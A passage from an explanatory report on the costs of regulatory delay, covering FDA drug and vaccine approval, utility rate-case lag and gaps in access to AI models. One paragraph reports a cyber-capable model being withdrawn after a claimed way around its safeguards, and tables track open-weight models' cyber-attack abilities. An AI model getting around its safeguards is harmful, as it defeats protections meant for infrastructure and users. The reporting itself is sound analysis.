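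The other calculation adds the work, schooling and social life that people gave up. Mulligan had estimated that shutting down all non-essential activity for six months would cost $4.3 trillion and cut private production by 25.4 percent. If a vaccine raises production by 5 percent, he counts 5/25.4 of that cost, about $0.85 trillion, as avoided. He assumes a smaller fall in deaths here because vaccinated people will mix more. The total ranges from $0.68 trillion, if production rises by 3 percent and deaths fall by a third, to $2.05 trillion, if production rises by 10 percent and deaths fall by two-thirds. Most of that range comes from the effect on production, which Mulligan assumes rather than measures.

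The answer also depends on which six months he means. The FDA authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020, well before the March to September 2021 window that experts had predicted. The estimate is a reasonable measure of the benefit of authorising them then instead of in June 2021. It is a much weaker measure of what authorising them in June 2020 could have gained, because Moderna had injected its first volunteer only that March, and the 90 percent in the formula was learned from later trials.

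Mulligan assumes that a six-month delay in approval postpones every later stage by six months. But the government was paying companies to manufacture doses during the trials, and about 14 million doses had been distributed by the end of December. If factories had kept running while the FDA waited, the stockpile would have sped up vaccination after approval and recovered some of the loss.

Even so, the case against waiting past December looks strong. Suppose that a faulty vaccine would have killed one in every 1,000 of 250 million recipients before anyone noticed. If each death is valued at $9.8 million, because many recipients were young and healthy, the loss would be about $2.5 trillion. Even if six more months of testing were certain to find the fault, the break-even rule would justify the delay only if the chance of such a fault was above 16 percent, using Mulligan's lowest estimate, or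 46 percent, using the highest. Tens of thousands of people had already taken the vaccines in trials, so a fault that common would probably have shown up unless it took a long time to appear.

Mulligan's more original point is that people turn to substitutes while they wait. During the pandemic they closed schools, worked from home and put off seeing the doctor, and nobody had to prove that any of this was safe or effective. One adult in five skipped or delayed an appointment for a serious health problem. Shops could sell thermometers to check for fever, while better tests for the virus waited for the FDA. Mulligan also cites research showing that many users of the painkiller OxyContin moved to heroin and illicit fentanyl after a harder-to-abuse version replaced the original in 2010.

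The benefit of releasing a product depends on what people would use instead. If that substitute is harmful, delay prolongs its harm as well as withholding the product's own benefit. But the FDA isn't responsible for all the harm from substitutes. Most states closed their schools on 16 March 2020, the same day that Moderna's first volunteer got an injection. No approval process could have prevented those closures, though faster vaccination might have reopened schools sooner in the many districts that were waiting for teachers to be vaccinated.

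### Ten trillion dollars for one year

Philipson, a former acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, has since produced a far larger estimate in a report from Unleash Prosperity, a free-market policy group where he is a senior fellow. The report values getting medical products to patients one year sooner at more than $10 trillion, and up to six years sooner at $49 trillion (Macias, 2026, *FDA delays cost Americans trillions and slow lifesaving drugs, new report says*).

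Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* describes this as taking a year off the FDA's "drug review process". The median review of a finished application already takes less than a year, so the saving would have to come from the trials. Philipson says as much when he complains that most of the decade is spent showing that a drug works, not that it is safe.

*The FDA's New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation* (Philipson, 2026) estimates the value of medical products as a multiple of their price. If someone would pay $100 a year to be able to brush their teeth, and a toothbrush costs $5, the toothbrush is worth 20 times its price. Philipson puts the multiple for medical products at about 15. Americans spent about $676 billion on them in 2024, so their value would be just over $10 trillion.

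That $10 trillion is roughly what a year of all medical products is worth to Americans, and most of those products, such as insulin, are already on sale. Speeding up trials brings forward only the products still in development. Suppose a year's new products add 5 percent to the total value. If each arrived a year early, the gain would be about $0.5 trillion a year, and it would take twenty years to reach $10 trillion, without any discount for the wait. For comparison, Mulligan put the cost of closing all non-essential activity in the country for a year at $8.6 trillion.

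The multiple of 15 is probably too high for this purpose as well. The average includes antibiotics and other treatments people would pay very large sums for, whereas a new drug often replaces one that works nearly as well. The article also makes no deduction for the weaker evidence that shorter trials would produce, although doctors need strong evidence to choose between drugs.

Unleash Prosperity is campaigning for the changes the report recommends. Its *Trump Can Win the Race To Cure Deadly Diseases* (2026) says the group's "advocacy affiliate" published the full paper, and lists six reforms, including wider "right to try" rules and more use of AI in approvals. A few weeks later, the government announced plans to shorten early research and to accept one late-stage trial, with supporting evidence, in many cases where companies had run two. Unleash Prosperity's *Hooray! FDA to Speed Up New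 Drugs* treated the announcement as "instant impact" from the study. The campaign doesn't make the number wrong, but it is a good reason to check how the number was calculated. Some of the proposed reforms could still be worthwhile even if the true gain were a twentieth as large as the estimate.

### A different standard for each disease

All the estimates so far are for delay in general. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, ask how strict the test for a particular drug should be. They weigh the side effects of a useless drug that is approved against the harm from leaving a disease untreated when an effective drug is rejected, then calculate the trial size and pass mark that minimise the total expected harm. The deadlier the disease, the more harm a wrongful rejection does, so the regulator should tolerate a higher chance of wrongful approval.

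Drug trials are commonly designed so that a useless drug passes no more than 2.5 percent of the time. Suppose that a working drug passes 80 percent of the time, and that half of all candidate drugs work. Out of 100 candidates, the regulator would approve about one useless drug and reject ten that work.

If the disease is so deadly that rejecting a working drug does five times as much harm as approving a useless one, the best pass mark for a trial of the same size lets through about 20 percent of useless drugs. Out of 100 candidates, the regulator now approves ten useless drugs and rejects only one that works, and total harm falls by about two-thirds. For a milder disease, where approving a useless drug does five times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the best figure is about 2.4 percent. That is almost exactly the conventional standard, so applying the standard to every disease treats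 them all as mild.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption about how many candidate drugs work. If only one in ten does, the tolerated chance of wrongful approval for the deadly disease drops from 20 percent to about 5 percent, because many more of the candidates are useless. A lenient standard could itself lower the share that work, by making it profitable for companies to test drugs they have little confidence in. The regulator would then need to tighten the standard again. Severity alone doesn't justify leniency either, because a drug for a deadly disease that already has a good treatment adds much less than the first drug for a disease without one.

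### Telephone services that came late

Utility regulators usually delay price changes rather than new products, but telephone service is an exception. The economist Jerry Hausman (1997) estimated what American consumers lost because regulators delayed two new services, voice messaging and mobile telephony. This was a case of approval delay because customers could not buy either service from the telephone companies during that time.

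Hausman used consumer surplus, as Peltzman had for drugs. He estimated the yearly surplus from each service after it went on sale and counted that amount as the loss for each year without it. Neither service posed a danger comparable to that of a toxic drug, so the delay could prevent little harm.

The service people bought after a delay may differ from the one they could have had earlier, so its value may not measure what they lost by waiting. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 million people subscribe to a mobile service at $40 a month, and that demand falls linearly to zero at $120. Customers gain $400 million a month in surplus. If the equipment available several years earlier would have pushed the price to $100, only 2.5 million people would have subscribed, and their surplus would have been $25 million a month. An analyst who applies the later figure to the earlier years overstates the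 loss sixteenfold.

The estimate is also uncertain because nobody observes what the keenest customers would have paid. The demand curve at high prices, where much of the surplus lies, is therefore partly a guess. Some people without voice messaging had answering machines as a partial substitute. Regulators might also argue that they were using the time to set rules for competition, which could have lowered prices later, but that benefit would have to be large to make up for years in which nobody could buy the service. An early launch could also have made equipment cheaper sooner by giving manufacturers a reason to improve it, so the effect of delay on prices could go either way.

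### Disasters that never happened

None of these calculations includes a disaster that regulation prevented everywhere. Gieringer counts harms from drugs that went on sale in at least one country, and Philipson and colleagues count harms from drugs that the FDA approved and later withdrew. If a company abandons a poisonous drug after early tests because it knows no regulator would approve the drug, the lives saved do not appear in the data.

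Rare disasters may also be absent from the historical record by chance. Suppose that looser rules would create a 1 percent chance each year of a drug disaster that kills 500,000 people. The average loss would be 50,000 lives a decade, ten times Gieringer's main figure for casualties avoided. Yet a thirty-year record like his would contain no such disaster about 74 percent of the time, and analysts who looked only at that record would conclude that the risk was zero. Vioxx is a milder example, since this one widely used drug may have done more harm than all the others in the estimate combined.

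In rare cases, delay can also do very great harm. Peltzman's data included no pandemic, and Mulligan points out that a dangerous one comes only once or twice a century. A calculation made in 2019 from ordinary drugs would have missed most of the benefit of fast approval in 2020.

Delay also doesn't prevent every disaster. Of the three largest drug disasters on Gieringer's list, the FDA's approval process stopped only thalidomide, and laboratory tests might not have been enough to do so, since 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to show the birth defects. In the 1960s an unusually concentrated asthma inhaler killed an estimated 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere, mostly through overuse that trials would not have reproduced. No company had submitted that version to the FDA. In Japan, by contrast, about 11,000 people suffered nerve damage linked to the diarrhoea drug clioquinol, and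 Gieringer thinks an American-style review could have prevented it. The FDA had ended non-prescription sales of the drug in 1961, nine years before Japan banned it.

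## How utility regulatory lag rewards cost cutting, and its record

Regulatory lag delays changes in a utility's prices rather than the introduction of a new product. Some economists have argued that regulators should keep the lag on purpose, because a company tries harder to cut its costs if its prices don't immediately fall too.

### Why fixed prices encourage savings

If a commission reset a utility's prices every month to cover its costs and a fair profit, the company would gain almost nothing by cutting its costs by $1 million a year, because prices would fall to match a month later. Customers would also soon be paying for any waste. When prices instead stay fixed until the next rate case, the company keeps what it saves in the meantime and pays for what it wastes. At the rate case, the commission lowers prices to match the reduced costs, and customers get the savings from then on.

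The economist William Baumol proposed in the late 1960s that regulators should deliberately set the length of regulatory lag. Alfred Kahn, also an economist, thought that commissions shouldn't try to adjust prices continuously. *State Performance-Based Regulation Using Multiyear Rate Plans for U.S. Electric Utilities* (Lowry, Makos and colleagues, 2017) quotes him as regarding the lag "not as a deplorable imperfection of regulation but as a positive advantage".

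Take a measure that costs a company 25 at the start and then saves 10 a year for ten years. The company carries it out just after a rate case, and the commission doesn't reimburse the 25. Without discounting, the results are:

| Years until prices change | Savings the company keeps | Company's gain after paying 25 | Savings customers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Loss of 15, so it declines | 0 |
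| 3 | 30 | 5 | 70 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 50 |

With a one-year lag, the company turns down a measure that would save 75 more than it costs. A three-year lag makes the measure profitable for the company. A five-year lag makes it more profitable, but customers wait two more years for the savings and receive 20 less.

Customers would gain most from this one measure with a lag of just over two and a half years. But to set that lag, a commission would need to know the cost and savings in advance, and other measures need longer lags. Suppose the company could also carry out a second measure that saves the same 10 a year but costs 45. It will do so only if the lag is longer than four and a half years. Customers receive 100 in total with a five-year lag, 50 from each measure, but only 70 with a three-year lag, all from the first. So a longer lag can leave customers better off if it leads to enough extra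 savings.

Lag can also affect what a company spends its money on. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out that if a commission allows a company to earn more on its capital than the capital costs to raise, the company has a reason to own too much equipment. *The Effect of Lagged Regulation in an Averch-Johnson Model* (Bailey and Coleman, 1971) added a lag to this theory. If the allowed return exactly equals the cost of capital, a lag gives the company a reason to choose the cheapest way to produce. Without a lag, prices would follow costs continuously and the company would earn the same whichever way it produced. If the allowed return is higher than the cost of capital, a short lag may change nothing, but beyond a certain length the overinvestment shrinks as the lag grows.

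American commissions seem to let utilities earn more than their cost of capital. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, estimate that over the past three decades the allowed return on shareholders' money has been one to five percentage points higher than investors would have required. They also estimate that each additional point leads companies to own 3 to 4 percent more capital. If they are right, a short lag may do little to stop companies from buying too much equipment, even if it encourages them to cut other costs.

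### How inflation turned lag into a burden

For about two decades after the Second World War, regulatory lag generally benefited American electricity companies. Bigger and better power stations made electricity cheaper to generate, and customers used more of it each year. Because prices stayed fixed between rate cases while average costs fell, profits rose. Costello (2013) notes in *Future Test Years* that utilities in the 1950s and 1960s consistently earned more than the return their commissions had authorised.

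According to a summary in *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism*, Joskow (1974) argued in *Inflation and Environmental Concern* that commissions tolerated this because they cared more about the price of electricity than about the company's rate of return. As long as prices weren't rising, they didn't actively enforce the limit on returns. He also found that utilities asked for more rate hearings when their average costs rose.

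Average costs began to rise in the late 1960s because of inflation, environmental rules and slower productivity growth, and oil prices soon pushed them up further. A survey that Lowry and colleagues reproduce counts 17 electricity rate cases from 1963 to 1967, 104 from 1968 to 1972 and 119 from 1973 to 1977. Companies asked to lower their prices in four of the first 17 cases and to raise them in all of the last 119.

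A second example shows why. Suppose a company collects 110 a year and spends 100, leaving 10 for its shareholders. Its sales don't grow, its prices stay fixed for five years, and its costs rise 4 percent a year:

| Year | Revenue | Costs | Left for shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 110 | 104 | 6 |
| 3 | 110 | 108.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 110 | 112.5 | Loss of 2.5 |
| 5 | 110 | 117 | Loss of 7 |

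Shareholders receive about 8 over the five years instead of 50. The company would still gain 25 over that time from the measure that costs 25 and saves 10 a year. Inflation doesn't reduce the reward for cutting costs, but the reward no longer makes up for the losses, and a company short of money may not be able to pay the 25.

*Regulatory lag fallacy*, an article in a trade journal for utilities, argues that how much inflation raises costs is unrelated to how much efficiency can lower them, and that an efficient company stands to lose the most because it has the fewest costs left to cut. This is a good objection to relying on lag alone when prices are rising quickly, but it doesn't show that companies would cut costs as much without a lag.

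Rising costs also give the company a reason to postpone investment. Suppose an old power line needs replacing, and the new one will cost 3 a year in financing and depreciation. If the company builds it just after a rate case, it bears 15 in costs over the five years before its prices include them. If it waits until just before the next rate case, it bears almost nothing, but customers rely on the old line for five more years. *Regulatory lag fallacy* makes the same point about any new or improved service that raises a company's costs.

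The companies usually responded by filing for new prices sooner. That shortens the lag, so they have less reason to save money just when their customers' bills are rising fastest. They also asked commissions to calculate prices differently. A commission bases prices on a company's costs during a twelve-month "test year". A past test year may begin two years before the new prices take effect. A future test year uses forecasts instead, and by 2013 Costello counted 23 states that allowed or required one, at least for electricity.

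Utilities argue for such changes on the grounds that they have a right to a reasonable chance of earning the authorised return, and that they can't earn it when costs grow faster than sales between rate cases. They consider the problem especially serious when they need to invest heavily. They also say that keeping companies financially sound serves customers in the long run.

Many commissions disagree. Costello, whose research institute's board was mostly state regulators, quotes a Utah order that lists the "dampening of the efficiency incentive of regulatory lag" among its concerns about future test years. Its other concerns include the difficulty of checking forecasts and the company's control of the information. Costello adds that a return below the authorised level may result from poor management, and that utilities didn't ask for future test years while their average costs were falling.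 He finds profits above the authorised return as troubling as profits below it.

Lowry and colleagues look for an effect of rate cases in the industry's productivity, which is its output divided by the labour, materials and capital it uses. These are average yearly growth rates for electricity, gas and sanitary utilities:

| Period | Utilities | All private business |
|---|---|---|
| 1949–72, when rate cases were mostly rare | 3.9 percent | 2.1 percent |
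| 1973–86, when they were frequent | About zero | 0.7 percent |
| 1987–98, when they were less frequent | 1.0 percent | 0.7 percent |

The figures fit the theory that a short lag weakens cost control, but they are weak evidence for it. Slower growth in electricity use in the 1970s directly reduced measured productivity, and companies had also built more power stations than they needed. Those problems would have led to more rate cases even if rate cases had no effect on productivity.

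### Savings that wait for the next rate case

When the date of the next rate case is fixed, a company has less reason to cut costs as that date approaches. Suppose prices change every five years. If the company carries out the measure that costs 25 units at the start of the fourth year, it keeps only 20 units of savings and loses 5 overall. If it waits two years, until just after prices change, it keeps 50 units of savings, but customers get the benefit five years later.

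A company can also change when it spends. If its prices include money for maintenance every year, it can put off the maintenance early in the period, keep the money, and do the work in the test year. The commission then sets high prices for the next period based on that year's high maintenance costs, so customers pay twice for some of the same work.

New Zealand's regulator tries to prevent such postponement with an "incremental rolling incentive scheme", which lets a company keep each saving for the same number of years, whenever the saving begins. Turner and Sappington (2024) explain in *Motivating Cost Reduction in Regulated Industries with Rolling Incentive Schemes* that, with five-year price periods, a company that makes a saving at the start of the fourth year keeps it for the last two years of that period and the first three of the next. The 25-unit measure is then worth 25 to the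 company whichever year it is adopted, so the company gains nothing by waiting. Regulators in Australia and Britain have used similar schemes.

Turner and Sappington also find that a rolling scheme can weaken a company's incentive to look for savings. In their model, a company has to search for savings and may not find any. With an ordinary fixed date, a saving is worth more the earlier the company finds it, so the company searches hard at the start. With a rolling scheme, a late saving is worth just as much as an early one, so the company loses less if its early search fails and may not search as hard. The rolling scheme can also make customers wait longer for lower prices.

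Customers often do better with the ordinary fixed date if the company can't hold back savings it has already found, and with the rolling scheme if it can and does. In the simplest version of the model, which has two-year periods and constant demand, the company holds back a saving it finds in the second year unless it values money received a year later at less than about 62 percent of the same amount now. Few companies are that impatient, so most would have a reason to wait. But in a range of examples where the company has at least four chances per period to make a saving, the ordinary date is better for customers overall. Real price periods usually last about five years, so a regulator shouldn't assume that the rolling scheme is an improvement.

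Massachusetts tried something similar on a larger scale, in a settlement that regulators approved in 2000. It let National Grid's local companies keep part of their savings for ten years after a long price plan ended. When the plan ended, National Grid asked for a large price increase, partly to replace old equipment, and made no claim for past savings.

Theorists also disagree about whether lag encourages new technology. According to *Explaining regulatory commission behavior in the electric utility industry*, Bailey argued that companies do research because the lag lets them profit from it, while Sweeney argued that a longer lag can slow adoption of new technology when prices follow costs.

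### Choosing when to file

Most American states have no fixed date for the next rate case. The utility usually decides when to ask for one, and it has little reason to ask if its profits are already high. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis looked for this behaviour in a database of more than 3,500 electricity and gas rate cases from 1980 to 2022. They found that the gap between the allowed return on shareholders' money and the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds was 0.14 percentage points larger for each extra year between rate cases.

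That is consistent with companies putting off rate cases when the existing terms suit them. However, interest rates fell during much of this period, so a return that a commission set years ago would look increasingly generous even if the company hadn't chosen the timing. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis adjust for the month, company and state, which may not remove this effect completely.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also find that allowed returns rise faster after interest rates go up than they fall after rates go down. In the long run about half of a change in interest rates reaches the allowed return in either direction, but the companies benefit from the difference in speed. They put the total cost of excessive returns at about $7 billion a year, with a range of $3–11 billion depending on how they estimate the return investors require. Most of this cost comes directly from the high returns rather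 than from unnecessary equipment. They don't estimate how much of the total is due to the timing of rate cases.

Lag can therefore reward a utility for lowering its costs, for example by reorganising its repair crews, but it can also let the utility earn more without improving anything, as when interest rates fall and it avoids a rate case. A fixed date for the next rate case would stop the utility from prolonging the lag for as long as it benefits.

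### Costs that pass straight to customers

A cost tracker, also called a rider, automatically passes changes in a particular cost on to customers between rate cases. Commissions first used trackers for large, unpredictable costs that companies had little control over, such as fuel. Joskow saw the spread of fuel trackers in the 1970s as further evidence that regulators respond to political pressures. By 2026, 37 states had them (Wiser, Barbose and colleagues, *Electric Utility Distribution Costs*, 2026).

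Because customers pay whatever the tracked cost is, the company gains nothing by reducing it. In the first example, a tracker would pass the saving of 10 a year to customers at once, and the company would never recover its 25. The company may also have more control over the cost than it appears to. A utility can't set the price of coal, but it can choose its suppliers and renegotiate its contracts. Wiser and colleagues cite research on ComEd, an Illinois utility that gave up its fuel tracker in 1997. ComEd bought its way out of existing contracts and switched to cheaper coal, and its fuel costs fell by 10 to 15 percent on average. This is only one company, but it illustrates how large a saving a company might overlook when customers pay the bill.

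There is also evidence that coal plants with regulated prices, which typically have fuel trackers, store about 9 percent more coal than comparable plants that sell at market prices. Some of that extra coal might protect customers from a shortage, so it isn't necessarily all waste.

Regulators in 41 states also let companies recover some construction costs outside an ordinary rate case. In Georgia, customers began paying towards two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant years before receiving any electricity from them, which moved some of the risk from shareholders to customers. The project's cost rose from about $14 billion in 2009 to about $39 billion by 2024, though this arrangement can't be blamed for the whole increase because nuclear projects have often gone over budget.

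A tracker can leave the utility with a share of any savings or overruns. When California's utilities installed digital electricity meters, the commission gave each company a cost forecast. San Diego Gas & Electric could keep 10 percent of anything it saved below the forecast. If costs went over a set limit, the company had to bear 10 percent of the first part of the excess, and the commission would examine anything beyond that. This gave the company some reason to cut costs, though much less than a price freeze would have.

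Regulatory lag can also make a company too eager to save. Wiser and colleagues point out that a utility can cut its costs between rate cases by neglecting the trees near its power lines, which can lead to more wildfires later. The company's accounts would still show a saving, so regulators who rely on lag also need to monitor service quality. Many of them penalize utilities for power cuts and poor customer service.

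### Multiyear plans and their results

A multiyear rate plan tries to keep the incentive without leaving the company exposed to inflation. It typically rules out a new rate case for four or five years and uses a formula to change prices or total revenue in the meantime. One common version is

revenue growth = inflation − *X* + growth in customers

where *X* is the productivity growth that the commission expects. With inflation of 4 percent, an *X* of 1 and customer growth of 1 percent, the company's revenue would rise 4 percent a year. That would cover the rising costs in the second example. The company would still keep the whole saving from the 25-unit measure, because the formula takes no account of its own costs.

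The formula works less well when a company suddenly needs to replace a lot of equipment, since *X* reflects long-run averages. Commissions often add a tracker for such investment, which brings back the problem the plan was meant to solve. Choosing *X* also causes arguments, and Lowry and colleagues say that some consultants will propose unusual values that suit their clients. (Lowry runs a consulting firm that works on these plans, so he has an interest in the subject too.)

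Lowry's firm built a computer model of how a hypothetical company would respond to different rules. If rate cases were held every five years instead of every three, the company's costs would fall by an extra 0.51 percent a year, or about 5 percent after ten years. If the company had to give customers a quarter of any unexpected profit, the figure would drop to 0.27 percent a year. These results depend on assumptions about what savings are available.

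Lowry and colleagues identified 29 American utilities that had, at some point since 1980, gone more than twelve years without a rate case. During those periods, productivity in their local distribution business grew 0.80 percent a year on average, compared with 0.52 percent for the whole sample over the same years. In their other years, the 29 companies did no better than average. The difference of 0.29 points a year is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it adds up to about 3 percent over ten years.

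Reverse causation is harder to rule out, because a company whose costs are growing slowly can put off a rate case. Lowry and colleagues acknowledge that some of these utilities had just finished building power stations, had merged with another company or had started with generous prices. Comparing each company with its own record in other years helps only a little, because it could also have been luckier in the years without a rate case.

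The results for formal plans are less encouraging than they first appear. When Lowry and colleagues add eleven utilities with such plans to the 29, the average advantage drops from 0.29 points to 0.22. That implies that the eleven beat the norm by only about 0.04 points a year. Two of them did very well:

| Company and period | Productivity growth per year | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Central Maine Power, 1996–2013 | 0.92 percent | 0.42 percent |
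| MidAmerican Energy, 1997–2013 | 1.16 percent | 0.42 percent |

The other nine, all in California and New York, must therefore have done slightly worse than the norm on average. One possible reason is that the 29 companies went much longer without a rate case than a typical plan allows.

MidAmerican, an Iowa utility, went seventeen years without raising its base rates. Its productivity had been falling by 1.37 percent a year before then, so it probably had a lot of room to improve. It also made money by selling electricity wholesale. After wholesale prices fell, it cut its planned spending on power lines, and in 2013 it filed a rate case that led to a $135 million increase over three years. The commission's staff found that its service reliability had stayed stable from 2002 to 2014, so the savings don't seem to have led to more power cuts.

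Experience in Canada looks better. Wiser and colleagues report on three electricity distributors in Alberta that had rate cases every two years until 2012 and then moved to multiyear plans. Their productivity had been falling by 2.3 percent a year, and under the plans it fell by 0.7 percent a year. Productivity in operations and maintenance went from falling 0.7 percent a year to growing 2.8 percent. Over roughly the same period, the yearly increase in a typical household bill, excluding the electricity itself, fell from 15.5 percent to between 4 and 6 percent. These results have no comparison group, and bill increases of 15 percent a year would probably have slowed eventually without the plans. But the large improvement in operations and maintenance fits the theory, because a company should find it easiest to save there.

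Together, these results make a saving of a few percent over a decade plausible. Lowry and colleagues consider 3 to 10 percent achievable. The American companies' record supports the low end of that range better than the high end, which relies on the computer model.

### Rate cases as electricity demand grows

In 2025 American utilities asked for $18.2 billion in rate increases, the most since the mid-1980s after adjusting for inflation. The average price of electricity rose 5.3 percent that year, about twice as fast as consumer prices overall. Wiser and colleagues count 404 rate cases from 2021 to 2025, about 81 a year, compared with 27 a year in the 1990s. Inflation explains some of the increase, because their count leaves out cases worth less than $5 million and rising prices push more cases over that threshold. Even so, companies that return to their commissions more often have less time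 to profit from any saving.

Commissions also approved 64 percent of the money that utilities requested from 2021 to 2025, up from an average of 52 percent over the previous two decades. The requests may have been better justified, or commissions may have examined them less closely. Wiser and colleagues don't take a position on which.

Growing demand could make lag either help or hurt utilities. A utility that sells more electricity at fixed prices keeps the extra revenue, as utilities did in the 1950s. From 2014 to 2024, sales grew fastest in most of Texas, the central Plains and much of the West. The cost of local distribution per unit of electricity fell in those regions, even though total spending on it rose quickly. But new customers need new equipment, which has become much more expensive since 2021.

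Of 22 utilities whose plans Wiser and colleagues examined, 20 intend to spend more on replacing and strengthening existing equipment in their local networks than on adding capacity, so new demand isn't the main reason for the planned spending. The figures mostly cover networks that serve homes and ordinary businesses, because the largest new users often connect directly to high-voltage lines.

If sales grow faster than costs, utilities have good reason to avoid rate cases, and commissions have to start the cases themselves to bring prices down, which they rarely do. If costs grow faster, utilities will file often and ask for more trackers. Letting the company choose the timing therefore makes customers overpay or weakens the incentive to cut costs. Fixing the date of the next rate case in advance, and using a formula to adjust prices for inflation until then, solves most of this problem,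 although the formula still works poorly for large investments.

Regulatory lag is useful when whoever can make improvements keeps the gains. If a utility's prices stay fixed regardless of what it spends on repairs, it has a reason to make repairs more cheaply. But when inflation changes its costs, fixed prices only move money between shareholders and customers, because the company can't reduce inflation. What the company can do during the wait and who benefits matter more than how long the wait lasts. Telephone companies waiting for permission to offer mobile service earned nothing from that service in the meantime. A rule that makes an AI developer wait would likewise need some other way to reward useful work during the delay.

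## Measured gaps in access to AI models

The evidence on drugs and electricity prices goes back decades. The evidence on AI is much thinner, but researchers have measured two gaps in access. The first, which resembles the drug lag, is how much later people in Europe get a new model than people in the United States. The second is how many months other developers need to match the leading model, which affects how long holding a model back can prevent harm.

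### Late releases in Europe

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Its *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that 11 percent of the releases reached the European Union later than the United States or not at all. The figure for the United Kingdom was 7 percent. Meta had the highest rates, about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

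GovAI also checked how long Europeans waited for whichever model ranked highest, since few of the 375 models can have been the best when they came out. People in the UK never had to wait, but people in the EU waited 71 days for the web app of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's leading model in early 2024. EU developers could build the model into their own products from the start, so some people there could presumably use it indirectly.

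GovAI counts 68 delays and non-releases. (It apparently counts a model twice if it was late in both places, since 11 percent and 7 percent of 375 add up to about 68.) The researchers looked in public sources for the most likely causes and attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

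The 56 attributions to regulation are tentative, and regulation may not have been the only cause. A company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it publicly, and may prefer not to mention a shortage of computers. The true number could therefore be lower than 56, though probably not low enough to make regulation a minor cause.

The main law involved was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies may use personal data, including to train models. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays. This is only weak evidence that the Act doesn't cause delays, because its rules for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, and regulators couldn't enforce them until a year later.

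Under the GDPR, a company that isn't sure whether its model is legal decides for itself to hold back, whereas American drug law makes a company wait for a regulator to approve its product. The UK has broadly similar data protection law but had fewer delays. GovAI attributes this to the EU enforcing its law more aggressively and being slow to explain how it applies to language models. Delays also became less common over time, perhaps because the law became clearer or the companies became more experienced. If clearer law was the reason, European regulators could have shortened the wait by explaining the rules sooner, without weakening privacy.

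GovAI measured only how late releases were. As with the drug lag, the length of a delay doesn't measure how much people lost by waiting. With Claude 3 Opus, people who could only use the web app lost at most 71 days of its advantage over the next-best chatbot.

The harm avoided is even harder to measure. A delay might stop a model from revealing personal details to European users, but it can't undo the training, which the company finished before the American release. The law may do more good by making companies careful about the data they use for their next model, but that effect can't be seen in release dates.

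Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, presents the study as evidence that these rules are stalling AI adoption. But the researchers didn't measure adoption, and the 11 percent includes delays with other causes. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, says more modestly in the same article that policymakers should consider delays in access when they design rules for AI.

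### American limits on access

GovAI found no delayed public releases of models in the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. By then, however, developers were giving some models only to selected organisations. One was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic later released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. According to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an article from the Brussels think tank CEPS, the US government ordered both models offline worldwide three days later, citing a claimed way around the safeguards.

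GovAI attributes the withdrawal to US export controls and suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does. GovAI measures delay relative to the United States, so its method would not detect a worldwide shutdown like this one, in which Americans also lost access.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had only recently got access to Mythos, after petitioning Anthropic for weeks. CEPS objects that the EU needs a private American company's permission to study a threat to its own infrastructure, and that the US government can end that access overnight. If a European law were slow to approve models, Europeans could at least change it.

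### How many months other developers trail

Researchers usually measure a model's lag by finding when the best model first reached the same score. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of general ability. On that index, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score by 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But GLM-5.1, released two weeks before Kimi K2.6 by another Chinese company, Z.ai, scored 149.9, a level OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached eight months earlier, in August 2025. The margins of error are several points wide, so an estimate based on a single model can easily be wrong by months.

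Averages over several models are steadier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's estimates, includes averages for general ability from 2025 and 2026. Other studies focus on cyber abilities, meaning how well a model can find software flaws and attack computer networks. They include *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and work by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. The newest estimate is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026.

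| Source and date | What it compares | Months that open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber abilities | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber abilities | 6 to 7 |

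AISI gives a range because it used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. Epoch AI's October estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because it uses different tests.

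The measured gap also depends on whether a test's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models trail the leaders by roughly four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not. Estimates from public tests may therefore understate the gap.

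The leading American developers are much closer to one another. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models that scored between 155 and 156 on Epoch AI's index. Google passed that level two weeks later, and Meta reached 155 in early April. A developer that holds back a model of ordinary frontier ability can therefore expect a rival to release a similar one within weeks.

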